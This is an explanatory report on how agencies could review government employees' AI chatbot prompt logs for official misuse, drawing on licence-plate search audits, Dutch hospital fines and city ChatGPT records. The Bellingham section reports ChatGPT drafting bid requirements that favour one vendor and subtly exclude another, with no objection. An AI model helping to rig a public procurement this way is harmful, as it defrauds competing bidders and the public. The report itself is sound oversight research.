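# Reviewing government staff's AI prompt logs for official misuse

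## What a prompt log records and why it is harder to review than an access log

Government employees in several countries now use AI chatbots to draft letters, summarise files and fix computer code. The employee types a request in ordinary language, called a prompt, and the chatbot writes an answer. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's chatbot platform, had 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Many of these systems keep the full text of prompts, and an agency could in principle search them for signs that officials are abusing their position.

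Agencies have an older record for checking misuse, the access log. It records who opened or searched which database entry and when, and sometimes the user's stated reason. The user enters that reason in a box or menu called the reason field. A prompt log stores what a user typed to an AI system and what it answered, along with the user's identity, the time and any attached files.

Official misuse occurs when an official uses a government tool for a purpose outside the agency's lawful work, or in a way that breaks a rule binding the official. Examples include a clerk looking up a neighbour's tax file, a manager having a chatbot write a pretext for punishing a critic, and a well-meaning employee pasting confidential files into a tool that the agency has barred for such files. An employee who fails to notice a chatbot's error has made a mistake but has not committed misuse.

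### Two entries side by side

Both entries in this table are invented.

| | Access log: a licence-plate search | Prompt log: a chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Police officer 4417 | Licensing analyst 0932 |
| Time | 14 March, 22:41 | 14 March, 14:05 to 14:22 |
| Action | Searched for one plate number | Asked for the late renewals in the attached file; pasted 14 names and asked which of them appear there; asked for inspection notices to the nine that match |
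| Reason field | "Stolen vehicle", with a case number | None |
| Attachment | None | Spreadsheet of 2,300 business licences |
| Result | Four camera sightings | A list, nine matches, nine draft letters |

A reviewer can check the first entry against other records to see whether the case exists, whether it involves that plate, and whether the officer was on duty at 22:41. Each check is a look-up in another database, and a computer can run all of them for every row in the log. The officer may have lied, since someone tracking a former partner's car can also type "stolen vehicle", but the lie is in a fixed field next to a case number that the computer can check.

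The conversation has no such field. The analyst never had to state a purpose, and the text has no set form that a computer could compare with a case file. The messages also have to be read together. The first and third requests are routine. If anything is wrong, it is in the second request and is apparent only alongside the other two, so all three would pass as ordinary office work if a reviewer or filter checked them one at a time.

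Even the whole conversation may not show whether the analyst misused the tool. She was doing her job if the 14 names came from a fraud referral, but preparing retaliation if they belong to people who signed a petition against the head of her department, and her words would be the same in both cases. The reviewer has to ask someone where the list came from, and that person may be the manager who supplied it. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, encountered a milder form of this problem with the ChatGPT histories of city employees. It was not always clear whether staff who asked policy questions were relying on the answers or only testing the chatbot.

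Prompt logs also cover a wider range of topics than access logs. A licence-plate database does one thing, so its reviewers can learn what normal use looks like. The US Department of Health and Human Services planned in 2025 to offer ChatGPT across all its divisions, and its privacy assessment (HHS, 2025) lists known uses including code assistance, meeting preparation, storytelling, scheduling help and "Wellness & Self-Reflection". A reviewer of that log needs to know a good deal about the department's work, and will also read things that employees would rather keep from a colleague.

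### Who holds the log, and when there is none

A copy of a conversation can be held by the agency, the supplier of the chat software, a contractor who runs the system, or the AI developer whose model generates the answers. Whoever holds the copy controls whether anyone can review it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs common services for the US federal government, offers other agencies a shared chatbot service called USAi, with models from several developers. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the service records prompts and responses, uploaded documents, the chatbot's web searches, and each user's IP address, location, clicks and ratings of answers. GSA runs the platform, but each partner agency manages its own staff's conversations. The agency's administrator can open the logs for a limited period before the system deletes them. The agency may use them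 for audits and for oversight by bodies such as its Inspector General, the internal watchdog.

GSA's documents differ on whether the models' developers can see what users enter and receive. Under the trial policy, model vendors cannot see prompts, responses or uploads. GSA's privacy assessment for its own employees' use of USAi (GSA, 2026) lists "AI Service Providers" among the recipients of prompt and response content. They receive it so that the models can process it, and their contracts ban its use for training. The two statements are compatible if those providers are cloud hosts that run the models without giving the developers access to the content, but GSA does not state this explicitly.

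A prompt log can also hold far more about the public than an access log does. According to *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) USAi* (2026), staff at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), a USAi customer that regulates mortgage finance, will upload case files on people referred for possible misconduct in mortgage transactions, and the models will help draft suspension papers. An access log would show only that an employee had opened such a file, but the prompt log contains the uploaded material, so anyone who reviews the employee's prompts also reads about the people in it.

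An agency has the least control over the log when staff use public chatbots. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) in Australia warns in *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) that what staff enter may go to the company that owns the tool, which probably stores it outside the state. Such use is fairly common. Sanford reported that the city of Bellingham steered its staff towards Microsoft's Copilot but still let them choose ChatGPT or other chatbots. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), military personnel said that colleagues had used commercial models for paperwork before the Pentagon supplied its own. If an employee used a personal account, the agency has no log and depends on the employee to hand over the history. An employee with something to hide can delete it first.

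Records officers disagree about whose record such a conversation is. The University of Washington considers a prompt that remains on a company's servers to be the university's record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) has set a narrower rule for US federal agencies since 21 August 2026. Under this guidance, an agency does not necessarily "receive" text that ChatGPT or Claude passively retains unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes.

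Under the same memo, an audit trail of employees' AI use does not become a federal record merely because an agency retains it. It becomes one if, for example, the security department suspects an employee of inappropriate use and captures the trail for its investigation. Agencies can discard non-records without an approved schedule, so records law lets them delete evidence of misuse at any time before someone suspects it. Privacy, security and litigation rules, which the memo does not address, can require more. The National Archives adds that some AI products let individual users turn the audit trail on or off, so an employee who misuses such a product may be able to prevent it from keeping a log.

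### What large deployments keep, and for how long

Thirty days is a recurring retention period at US civilian agencies. GSA deletes or sanitises its own staff's raw prompts and responses after 30 days, and HHS stores ChatGPT conversations for the same period. If a member of the public complains six weeks after the event, the raw text is already gone. GSA also keeps a redacted version for analytics and product improvement, with no stated end date. Its chief AI officer has promised to publish findings on how agencies use the service, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). Redacted text works well for that purpose, but it makes a suspicious request hard to trace to a person.

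GSA states that it has not deployed USAi "as an employee surveillance tool", but it logs activity for "administrative oversight and compliance", sets automatic alerts for anomalous activity, and periodically reviews access and activity logs. Employees cannot opt out of the audit logging. The assessment describes five roles with access to the data, none of which includes reading conversations to look for misuse. For example, technical support staff see limited interaction data when an incident requires it, and security staff see audit logs and security events. FHFA goes a little further and reserves the right to use its staff's conversations to "monitor for appropriate use".

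The US Privacy Act of 1974 makes targeted checks of prompt logs harder. It requires a public notice for any set of records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. GSA holds that no such notice applies to USAi, because it does not regularly retrieve the information that way. FHFA states that neither it nor GSA searches the platform by personal identifier, and HHS says it does not retrieve records by personal data. But if a colleague reported an official, most people would start by searching for the official's name. An agency that wanted to do this routinely would have to revisit the basis on which it runs the system.

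The Treasury Department has built something closer to a review system. According to U.S. Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), the chatbot deletes uploaded files after 48 hours and conversations after 30 days. OpenAI's Compliance API, a data connection, forwards prompts, conversations and the names of uploaded files to the department's security operations centre. The department keeps an audit log to check that users follow its rules of behaviour, and it does have a Privacy Act notice for retrieving account records by name. But the connection does not forward the files themselves. If the licensing analyst had worked there, a reviewer who opened her conversation on the third day would have known the spreadsheet's name but might have had no way to see its rows.

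The only privacy risk Treasury identifies in its assessment is that users will put restricted information into the chatbot. This is also GSA's main concern. Their monitoring is therefore better suited to finding restricted information than to detecting official misuse, because software can fairly easily spot a Social Security number in a prompt, but an improper motive leaves no such pattern.

The Pentagon has published less about GenAI.mil. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and now also carries versions of ChatGPT and Grok, as Fortune (2026) reported. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted OpenAI's public statement that data on the platform "remains isolated to the government environment" and does not train the company's public models. The statement does not cover how long the department keeps prompts or who inside it may read them. Service members were asking DefenseScoop's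 reporters about both in the first weeks, and the office that runs the platform did not answer the outlet's detailed questions before publication.

The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), issued four months before the launch, requires owners of AI systems to capture every part of an interaction, from the prompt and the output to later revisions and feedback, in a form that supports traceability and auditing. They must then work out which parts count as official records. But the order applies to the Army, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office owns GenAI.mil. An earlier military chatbot, NIPRGPT, had continuous automated alerts on all its logs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ*. Those alerts were for cybersecurity, not for judging whether an authorised user had a proper purpose.

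Australia is at an earlier stage. The Australian Government's *GovAI Chat* describes plans for a first trial of the federal government's own chatbot in April 2026 and a second in July. The government's *GovAI Chat (Coming 2026)* promises "auditable" responses to all public servants, but neither document defines the word. Queensland is more specific about its own system, QChat, which may hold only records of transitory or short-term value. The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* requires agencies to document all their interactions with generative AI. Agencies that use Copilot or ChatGPT instead of QChat must find out the product's retention settings themselves.

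None of the four US privacy assessments, from GSA, FHFA, HHS and Treasury, commits its agency to reading a set number or share of conversations.

### A model agency

A hypothetical agency illustrates how much staff time such a commitment would take. Its 100,000 staff hold 1,000,000 conversations a day with a chatbot. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 33,300 hours a day, which is the full working day of some 4,170 people, or one reader for every 24 employees. A team of 20 could read 4,800 conversations a day. Two minutes is also optimistic for a case like the licensing analyst's, where the reader has to open a spreadsheet and trace a list of names.

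Ten conversations per employee per day is heavy use by the standard of early 2026. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a Pentagon count of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May, about five and a half months after GenAI.mil launched. At that rate, 100,000 users would send roughly 27,000 prompts a day, and the same 20 readers could review almost a fifth of them even if every prompt were a separate conversation. The current rate per person is probably higher, because many of those users joined late. The model agency represents a workplace where staff use the chatbot for most tasks.

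The review rate is the share of logged events that a person examines, and for the team of 20 it is just under 0.5%. Random sampling selects entries for review by chance, so that every entry has a known probability of being read. Triage is automated sorting that determines which entries a person reads first. Anomaly detection is a form of triage that flags activity that is unusual for a user, role or agency.

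Four more terms describe how well any such method works. To see how they relate, suppose that 100 of the day's million conversations are misuse and that a filter flags 500 conversations, including 80 of those 100.

- The base rate is the share of all entries that are in fact misuse, here 0.01%.
- Recall is the share of true misuse that the method flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged entries that turn out to be misuse: 80 out of 500, or 16%.
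- The false alarm rate is the share of innocent entries that the method flags: 420 out of 999,900, or about 0.04%.

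## How often access logs are checked, and how misuse comes to light

Police forces and hospitals hold large access logs, and a few published records show how often anyone checks them. One Dutch hospital made one check on its own initiative in ten months, and another made two in fifteen and a half months. In the United States, police officers have allegedly searched for the same person's car hundreds or thousands of times before their departments acted.

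### Licence-plate searches in the United States

An automated licence-plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs passing vehicles and stores each plate number with the place and time. Flock Safety, the most prominent supplier, told The Washington Post for *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* that its more than 120,000 cameras record 20 billion scans a month. An officer with a login can type in a plate number and see where the car has been without getting a warrant. The results sometimes include other cities and states, because departments can share their data. The system logs each search, and the officer's department can inspect the log.

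In a 2026 investigation, a newspaper counted at least 50 law-enforcement officers who had been charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officer was spying on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In some other cases, they have not said who the target was.

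One of the accused was Michael Steffman, police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta. After he and Marci Bakely broke up in late 2023, he kept sending her texts that showed he knew where she had been. She put cameras around her house and asked a mechanic three times to search her car for a tracker. In July 2024 he told her that he had looked her up with a "Flock camera" and would not do it again. Months later she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles search logs released under public-records laws. She entered her plate number. Steffman had searched for her and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. He searched for Bakely's car over a period of about 13 months, with many of the searches between midnight and 4 a.m.

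Bakely asked a court for a restraining order in August 2025. The judge denied it for lack of evidence but suggested she complain to the sheriff, whose office referred the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. Bureau agents arrested Steffman that November on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of plate readers. He died in April 2026, before trial.

The police chief's searches had been in the log all along, under his own account, but anyone in the department who questioned them would have been questioning the boss. Once Bakely came forward, the logs were good evidence, and Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has cited investigators' use of them to argue that the company's safeguards work. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, includes four other men who led police agencies in its list *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.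 In Milwaukee, the detective assigned to investigate a colleague's plate searches now faces charges over searches of his own.

Some of the alleged search totals on the list are so high that even a crude check should have caught them. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, obtained an indictment against an officer who allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 searches. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a deputy looked up his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. A monthly list of the plates each officer searched most often would probably have put all three near the top, without anyone having to judge why they ran the searches.

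Few rules require such a list. No federal law governs the use of plate readers, and the Policing Project at New York University found that 13 states require police departments to audit their officers' searches. In other states, each police agency decides for itself. The country has roughly 18,000 agencies, and The Washington Post found that many of them conducted only limited oversight. Flock also makes its main safeguards optional, and about a quarter of its customers have switched on an automated audit tool it introduced in April 2026.

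An officer in Niceville, Florida, who pleaded no contest to stalking and computer misuse, told a newspaper that nearly everyone in his department misused its search system and that audits were too rare. His chief answered that the department had audited its searches and found misuse only by him. Both have an interest in the answer, because widespread misuse would make the officer look less culpable and the department look worse. It would help an outsider judge between them if the department published the share of searches it reviewed, the number someone had read, and the number that looked improper.

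### How the cases surfaced

The Institute for Justice's list had 90 entries in the autumn of 2026. Most give the officer's alleged conduct and the outcome but not how anyone found out. Eighteen include that information, and the first column of numbers in the table below sorts them by how the alleged misuse was discovered. The second column comes from the firm's wider collection, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which listed 197 incidents, including camera errors and improper data sharing between agencies. Outside the stalking category, 14 of its entries about individual users state or strongly suggest how the incident was discovered.

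| How the misuse came to light | Tracking of partners, exes, rivals or relatives | Other misuse by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| The person searched, or another member of the public | 7 | 2 |
| A reporter | 5 | 2 |
| An internal audit | 6 | 9 |
| A colleague's report | 0 | 0 |
| An investigation of someone else | 0 | 1 |
| **Entries with a known route** | **18** | **14** |

The numbers are small, and some cases could be classified differently. For instance, three of the nine audit cases in the second column are employees in Coweta County, Georgia, who resigned during an audit of their searches, but something else may have prompted that audit. The zeros for colleagues may only mean that press reports didn't mention the colleagues who reported misuse.

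The Institute for Justice credits victims with exposing a larger share of cases than this tally does. It concludes from press coverage of its stalking cases that most surfaced after victims went to the police, usually with a wider complaint of stalking, and that only a few began with an internal investigation. The 72 entries that don't record how the misuse came to light probably explain much of the difference. Steffman's case is one of them, and by the newspaper's account it would be the eighth brought by a victim. Audits may also be exposing more cases than before, since four of the six audit cases in the stalking column date from May 2026 or later.

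Victims of stalking are more likely than other victims to detect misuse, because stalkers often give themselves away. In Kechi, Kansas, a police lieutenant described to his ex-wife the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday. A stranger whose plate an officer looks up out of curiosity gets no such hint. When officers search for their own cars, as several in the database did, nobody outside the department has a reason to complain. That would help explain why audits uncovered nine of the 14 cases in the second column.

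Much misuse of a chatbot would resemble the second column. The nine business owners on the licensing analyst's list would each receive an inspection notice, with no indication that they were listed because of a political petition. Complaints would be a poor substitute for review here, because the people affected would not know they had anything to complain about.

Reporters found some cases by checking copies of records that police departments already held and could have checked themselves. Journalists from TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, noticed unusual patterns in one sheriff's audit data, and investigators then arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. A Washington Post reporter read public logs and prompted the investigation of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana.

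The known cases over-represent officers who searched often, victims who noticed and places that release their logs. An officer who makes one search on a criminal's behalf and keeps quiet is much harder to find. In one case in the wider database, an officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, allegedly looked up an undercover investigator's vehicle at the request of a drug suspect. The database also includes a retaliation case, in which deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, allegedly ran more than 100 searches on the car of a man who had filed a complaint against one of them. Nobody can work out from the known cases how many similar searches have gone undetected.

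### Two Dutch hospitals

Hospitals, though not government offices, have the same problem with authorised staff who look at patient files without a proper reason. Two Dutch hospital cases also include a count of the log checks, which the American reporting lacks. The Dutch data protection regulator fined both hospitals under the European Union's privacy law because they checked their logs too seldom and let staff open patient files with only a username and password.

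| | HagaZiekenhuis, The Hague | OLVG, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to October 2018 | January 2018 to mid-April 2019 |
| Checks on the hospital's own initiative | 1 | 2 |
| Checks on request | 6 | 8 |
| What its own policy required | One patient file every two months | A sample every four weeks |
| Fine | €460,000, later cut to €350,000 | €440,000 |

In April 2018, the hospital HagaZiekenhuis reported to the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that staff had looked into the file of a well-known Dutch person. According to the regulator's decision to fine the hospital, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), 197 employees had opened the file. The hospital first concluded that 100 of them had no right to, and later lowered the number to 85. This was the only check the hospital made on its own initiative, and it chose the file because so many people had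 looked at it. It made six other checks at the request of patients and employees, and found nothing improper.

For 2019 the hospital planned to check six randomly chosen patient files. It defended the low number by pointing to the work involved. The log lists everyone who opened a file but does not show who was treating the patient, so an employee has to establish who was on the treatment team and compare each line of the log with that list by hand. Retrieving the log and establishing the team took about eight hours per file, which the hospital estimated was a third to a half of the total work. A full check would therefore take 16 to 24 hours, and six checks would take one person between two and four working weeks.

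The regulator considered six files a year far too few for a hospital with 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits. That is one file for every 4,750 admissions, before counting outpatients. The regulator also objected that purely random checks do not target the places where misuse is most likely. It argued that neither random checks nor complaints are enough, so a hospital has to review its logs systematically.

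The regulator did approve of HagaZiekenhuis's proposal to check every emergency override of its access controls each week. Staff can override the controls after seeing a warning on the screen and being asked for a reason. The weekly check doesn't cover an employee who uses ordinary permissions to open a neighbour's file, and the regulator wanted more done about that as well.

The hospital complained that the law does not state how many checks a year are enough, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. The complaint was reasonable, because the decision approved a weekly review of all overrides and rejected a check of six ordinary files a year, which leaves a wide range in between. A court reduced the fine in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy penalties.

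Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2020) describes OLVG's two sample checks as reviews of emergency overrides by particular groups of staff, and neither drew patient files at random. The first covered nurses and trainee doctors over three months and produced one page of totals with a graph and no analysis. The second covered 181 students who worked at the hospital and produced eight pages. Each of the eight other checks looked at one patient's file, at that patient's request. Under its own policy, OLVG should have drawn about 17 samples in the same period.

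An OLVG representative told the inspectors that the individual checks had found very few irregularities, so there was no particular reason to plan another sample. But those checks covered only eight files, all picked out by patients, at a hospital that treats about 500,000 people a year, so they could hardly have revealed a wider problem. There were already other reasons to look. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021), the regulator began its inquiry after a tip from a member of the public, media reports, and two notices from the hospital itself about students and other staff who had opened records without needing to.

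OLVG changed its method during the investigation. In May 2020 it began scoring each file access by how likely it was to be improper. Since June 2020, at least once every two weeks, staff have printed out the 50 highest-scoring events from a randomly chosen day and investigated the suspicious ones. They print out at least 1,300 events a year this way. The regulator accepted that the hospital had ended the violation, and OLVG did not appeal the fine.

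### What a low review rate can and cannot tell

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has backed Flock, told The Washington Post that the known cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the country's hundreds of thousands of officers. He called the problem "truly a nonissue". Even among Flock's 140,000 active users, the 46 cases involving its system come to about one in 3,000. But those cases include only officers who were caught, so if departments seldom read their logs, the true number could be much higher.

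It would also be wrong to infer from a low review rate that misuse must be widespread. At HagaZiekenhuis, roughly half of the people who opened the famous patient's file had no right to, while checks of six other files found no abuse. The hospital examined the famous file because it was exceptional, so the rate of misuse there can't be applied to other files. The six clean files are also weak evidence, because even if they had been chosen at random, the result would have been consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with improper access to as many as 39% of the hospital's files. Checks on this scale could not have shown whether misuse was rare or common.

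Some departments have found more misuse once they looked for it. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after Flock's audit tool flagged signs of misconduct. On the Institute for Justice's list of stalking cases, which goes back to 2021, 36 of the 90 entries are dated July 2026 or later, when press coverage and new audits had drawn attention to the problem. The institute dates some cases by when the misuse began and others by when the public first heard of it. More scrutiny probably accounts for much of the rise, because it is hard to believe that two-fifths of the stalking on the list began that summer, though part of the rise may reflect more cameras and more users.

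### How reason fields decay

A reason field should make review quicker by letting a reviewer compare the officer's stated purpose with the search, but many officers type as little as the system will accept. During its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained the reasons for 230,000 searches over two years. The three most common entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", made up nearly a third. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

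Other cities' logs look similar. In Joplin, Missouri, DeFlock Joplin, an advocacy group that campaigns against the cameras, found that 85% of searches had a one-word justification, such as "suspicious" or "drugs", and that fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. The Houston Chronicle found much the same in Houston, where the overwhelming majority of police searches had minimal justification or none.

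An officer may fill in the box many times a week. A careful answer takes longer than a careless one, and it brings him no benefit if supervisors never ask about either. Once most honest officers write "inv", a dishonest one can write the same thing instead of inventing a story, and his entry will look like theirs.

A menu of permitted reasons would eliminate entries like "la la la la" and make the reasons easier to count. It would do less to prevent lying, because an officer can choose "stolen vehicle" from a list as easily as type it. A compulsory case number is a stronger safeguard, because a computer can check it. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that every search should require one. Flock said in 2025 that it would let departments require case numbers from their own officers, but the requirement remains optional.

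The objection to requiring a case number is that police sometimes need to look up a plate quickly, perhaps before anyone has opened a case. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises agencies and technology companies, warned that rules that significantly limit plate readers could discourage officers from using them at all. A department could partly address this concern by letting officers add the case number later and reviewing the searches that never get one. By the campaigners' figures, reviewers in Joplin would have had to check more than 97% of all searches, so the rule would work only if officers first began recording case numbers much more often.

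Reason fields are poor, but misuse can sometimes be detected from them. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer admitted labelling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint. A reviewer can test such an entry by looking for the welfare call. In Akron, Ohio, someone in the police department tracked a prominent activist who had criticised the police and entered "activist recording" as the reason. That reason was apparently candid, and it broke the department's policy. A reviewer could have caught it just by reading the field.

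Britain, by contrast, no longer legally requires law-enforcement bodies to log their justification for consulting or disclosing personal data in an automated system. Section 82 of the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* removed that requirement from the Data Protection Act 2018, as Forbes Solicitors' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the section took effect two months later. The government defended its changes to data protection law partly as a way to cut police bureaucracy, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law* (2025).

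The American logs give that argument some support. If three stock codes make up a third of the entries, officers are spending time on a record that hardly anyone could use. But the British change also removes the kind of evidence that officers' own words provided in cases like Menasha and Akron. Unless a force chooses to keep the field, a reviewer who doubts a search can see who made it and when, but has to ask the officer why, perhaps months later. The same is true for someone reviewing a prompt log that has no reason field.

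## What was found when people read officials' prompts

People often tell a chatbot their reasons, because it works better when they explain what they want. According to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract*, a city employee in Washington state told ChatGPT in early 2025 to write a contract requirement that would exclude a particular software company "without explicitly saying so". Reporters found the message in a large release of public records, and the city began an investigation after the reporters asked about it.

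### Thousands of pages from two cities

KNKX, a public radio station, and Cascade PBS, a public broadcaster, set out to learn how local governments used ChatGPT, not to find misuse. They asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of logs. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully. The newsrooms received thousands of pages, with conversations from nearly every department in the two cities.

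Sanford (2025) reported in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that most of the conversations were mundane. Staff used ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets, summarise meetings and make emails sound friendlier. A firefighter asked for made-up medical emergencies to train recruits, and a library employee asked for summaries of children's books. Some of the material was private, including many employees' requests for help with cover letters for other jobs and one employee's request for help politely declining a birthday invitation.

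Before the reporters received these logs, the city's records officers redacted confidential material, including computer code for tracking homeless encampments and a police detective's messages about an open case. Someone who prepared the contract messages for release may have been troubled by them, but no investigation began until the reporters contacted the city in December 2025. Records officers look for text that the law allows them to withhold, which does not include a request to favour one bidder.

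The messages may have been easy to overlook, because the problem was in the wording of a few requests, and a summary of the employee's task would have sounded like ordinary office work. In August 2025, Sanford listed researching enterprise software and "writing evaluation matrixes for contracts" among the complex tasks that staff entrusted to ChatGPT. The contract story was out by early January 2026, when NWPB (2026) broadcast an interview with him about it. He may have spotted the messages early and spent the months between checking them, or the August line may refer to other contracts.

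### The Bellingham contract

The employee was managing the replacement of Bellingham's ageing utility billing software, which has to process more than 400,000 payments a year. Staff from three departments watched demonstrations by five vendors and preferred two, VertexOne and Origin SmartCity. After a second round in late February 2025, the employee emailed a colleague that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on technology.

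State law generally requires cities to invite competing bids. The employee thought this would be redundant and drafted an email to the purchasing manager calling bidding "jumping through hoops to buy this product we have already thoroughly explored". ChatGPT helped make the email more respectful. The employee also asked whether Bellingham could piggyback on a contract that the city of Kent was drafting with VertexOne. The purchasing manager said no and insisted on the standard process.

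The employee then used ChatGPT to write the documents for that process. One was a requirements matrix, a checklist that every bidder had to fill in. The employee asked for requirements "that would favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". ChatGPT produced five, and two of them appear word for word in the final matrix. One called for fully managed, cloud-based services, and the other for a long-term support plan and at least ten years of financial viability.

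ChatGPT had also written that Origin SmartCity used third-party software for part of its platform. The employee asked for a requirement that the product not be built on top of another platform, then asked ChatGPT to tailor the requirement to exclude Origin SmartCity. ChatGPT described the new wording as a version that "subtly excludes Origin SmartCity without explicitly naming it". The city used that wording verbatim too. ChatGPT's replies contained no objection to the request.

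The final matrix had 350 requirements, and at least 16 of them matched ChatGPT's output word for word. KNKX traced three of the matches to requests to favour or exclude a vendor. The other matches may have come from harmless drafting.

Thirteen companies applied during a bidding period of 13 days, the legal minimum. The employee sat on the selection committee, whose members all gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. VertexOne finished first with 275 points, and Origin SmartCity came second with 190. VertexOne had estimated its price at $2.5 million over five years, compared with $1.45 million for Origin SmartCity and less than $1 million for several others. Mayor Kim Lund approved a $2.7 million contract with VertexOne on 17 June 2025.

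Lund called the allegations "very serious" and said that using AI to get around the city's purchasing policies was unacceptable. She asked people to reserve judgement because the city's initial assessment suggested "more context than what's available at face value". The newsrooms did not name the employee, whom the city had not found responsible for any wrongdoing when the story came out. The city expected its independent investigator to finish in early 2026, but it does not appear to have published the findings.

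The records contain no sign that the employee had a financial motive or a connection to any of the bidders. The emails suggest the employee believed the city had already found the best product and saw the bidding as a formality. Rigging the bidding would still be official misuse, even if the employee gained nothing. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that the exchanges sounded like a "major red flag", although he would not give a legal conclusion without knowing all the facts.

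It is harder to tell whether the requirements changed the result. The employee's colleagues had reportedly preferred VertexOne before anyone wrote the matrix. ChatGPT's explanations were also partly guesswork. It justified one requirement by saying that Origin SmartCity "may focus more" on other products, so that requirement may not have hurt the company. An investigator could check by rescoring the bids without the suspect requirements, but would need the bids and the committee's score sheets.

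The log supplied evidence of intent, which is usually the hardest part to prove. Hamilton said that officials who write biased requirements tend to make them so technical that outsiders can hardly detect the bias, and that such cases usually surface through a whistleblower. Origin SmartCity could have read the whole matrix and found only neutral language. The messages were available because the employee's ChatGPT history still existed when the records request arrived. Under a 30-day retention limit like the one at GSA or HHS, they would probably have been deleted before the mayor approved the contract.

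### One city manager's complete history

The most complete disclosure came from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments to find out whether officials were using chatbots to write laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few conversations. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, exported the entire history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Reading them all would take about 66 hours at the two minutes per conversation assumed for the model agency.

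In the prompt that made headlines, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The timing matters because the prompt looks like an admission. In March 2026 the city council passed a data centre ordinance, mostly written by ChatGPT, without holding a public hearing. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that Spell learned of the problem in April from Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. He wrote the prompt later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her.

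The prompt therefore doesn't show that Spell had planned to avoid a hearing. He may have wanted to conceal a breach he had just learned about, or to avoid conceding a legal point he thought was arguable. Georgia law requires a hearing before a zoning decision. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that Spell told Transformer this ordinance might not have needed one because it did not explicitly amend the zoning code. A reviewer would need the email he actually sent and a legal opinion on the ordinance to decide between the two readings. In May the council rescinded the ordinance and banned new data centre applications for a year.

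Other parts of the log suggest carelessness. The ordinance refers to a heavy industrial zone, which Kingsland's code reportedly doesn't have. For a separate ordinance on water systems, Spell accepted ChatGPT's offers of further documents by typing "yes". The city's water superintendent had read that ordinance before the council voted, but he later told Transformer that he did not recognise its $50 inspection fee and that its $25 annual fee should have been a one-time charge. Spell responded that "every single ordinance does get human review". The council was free to adopt text from a chatbot, so these are mistakes rather than misuse, though they could have cost residents money.

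The data centre ordinance also let the city manager approve alternatives to its cooling rules, a power Kingsland normally gives to its council or planning commission. If Spell had asked for that power, it would be more serious than the email. If the clause came from ChatGPT or the DeKalb County draft he had pasted in, he may not have noticed it. A reviewer could find out where the clause came from by comparing the prompts, the county's draft and the final text.

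### A British minister's questions

In Britain, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in the role. This prompted a request in January 2025 for an export of his full ChatGPT history. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), withheld it, as its *Response* (2025) records. A second request covered only what he had written "in his capacity as the Secretary of State", and in March DSIT released a plain-text copy of those conversations.

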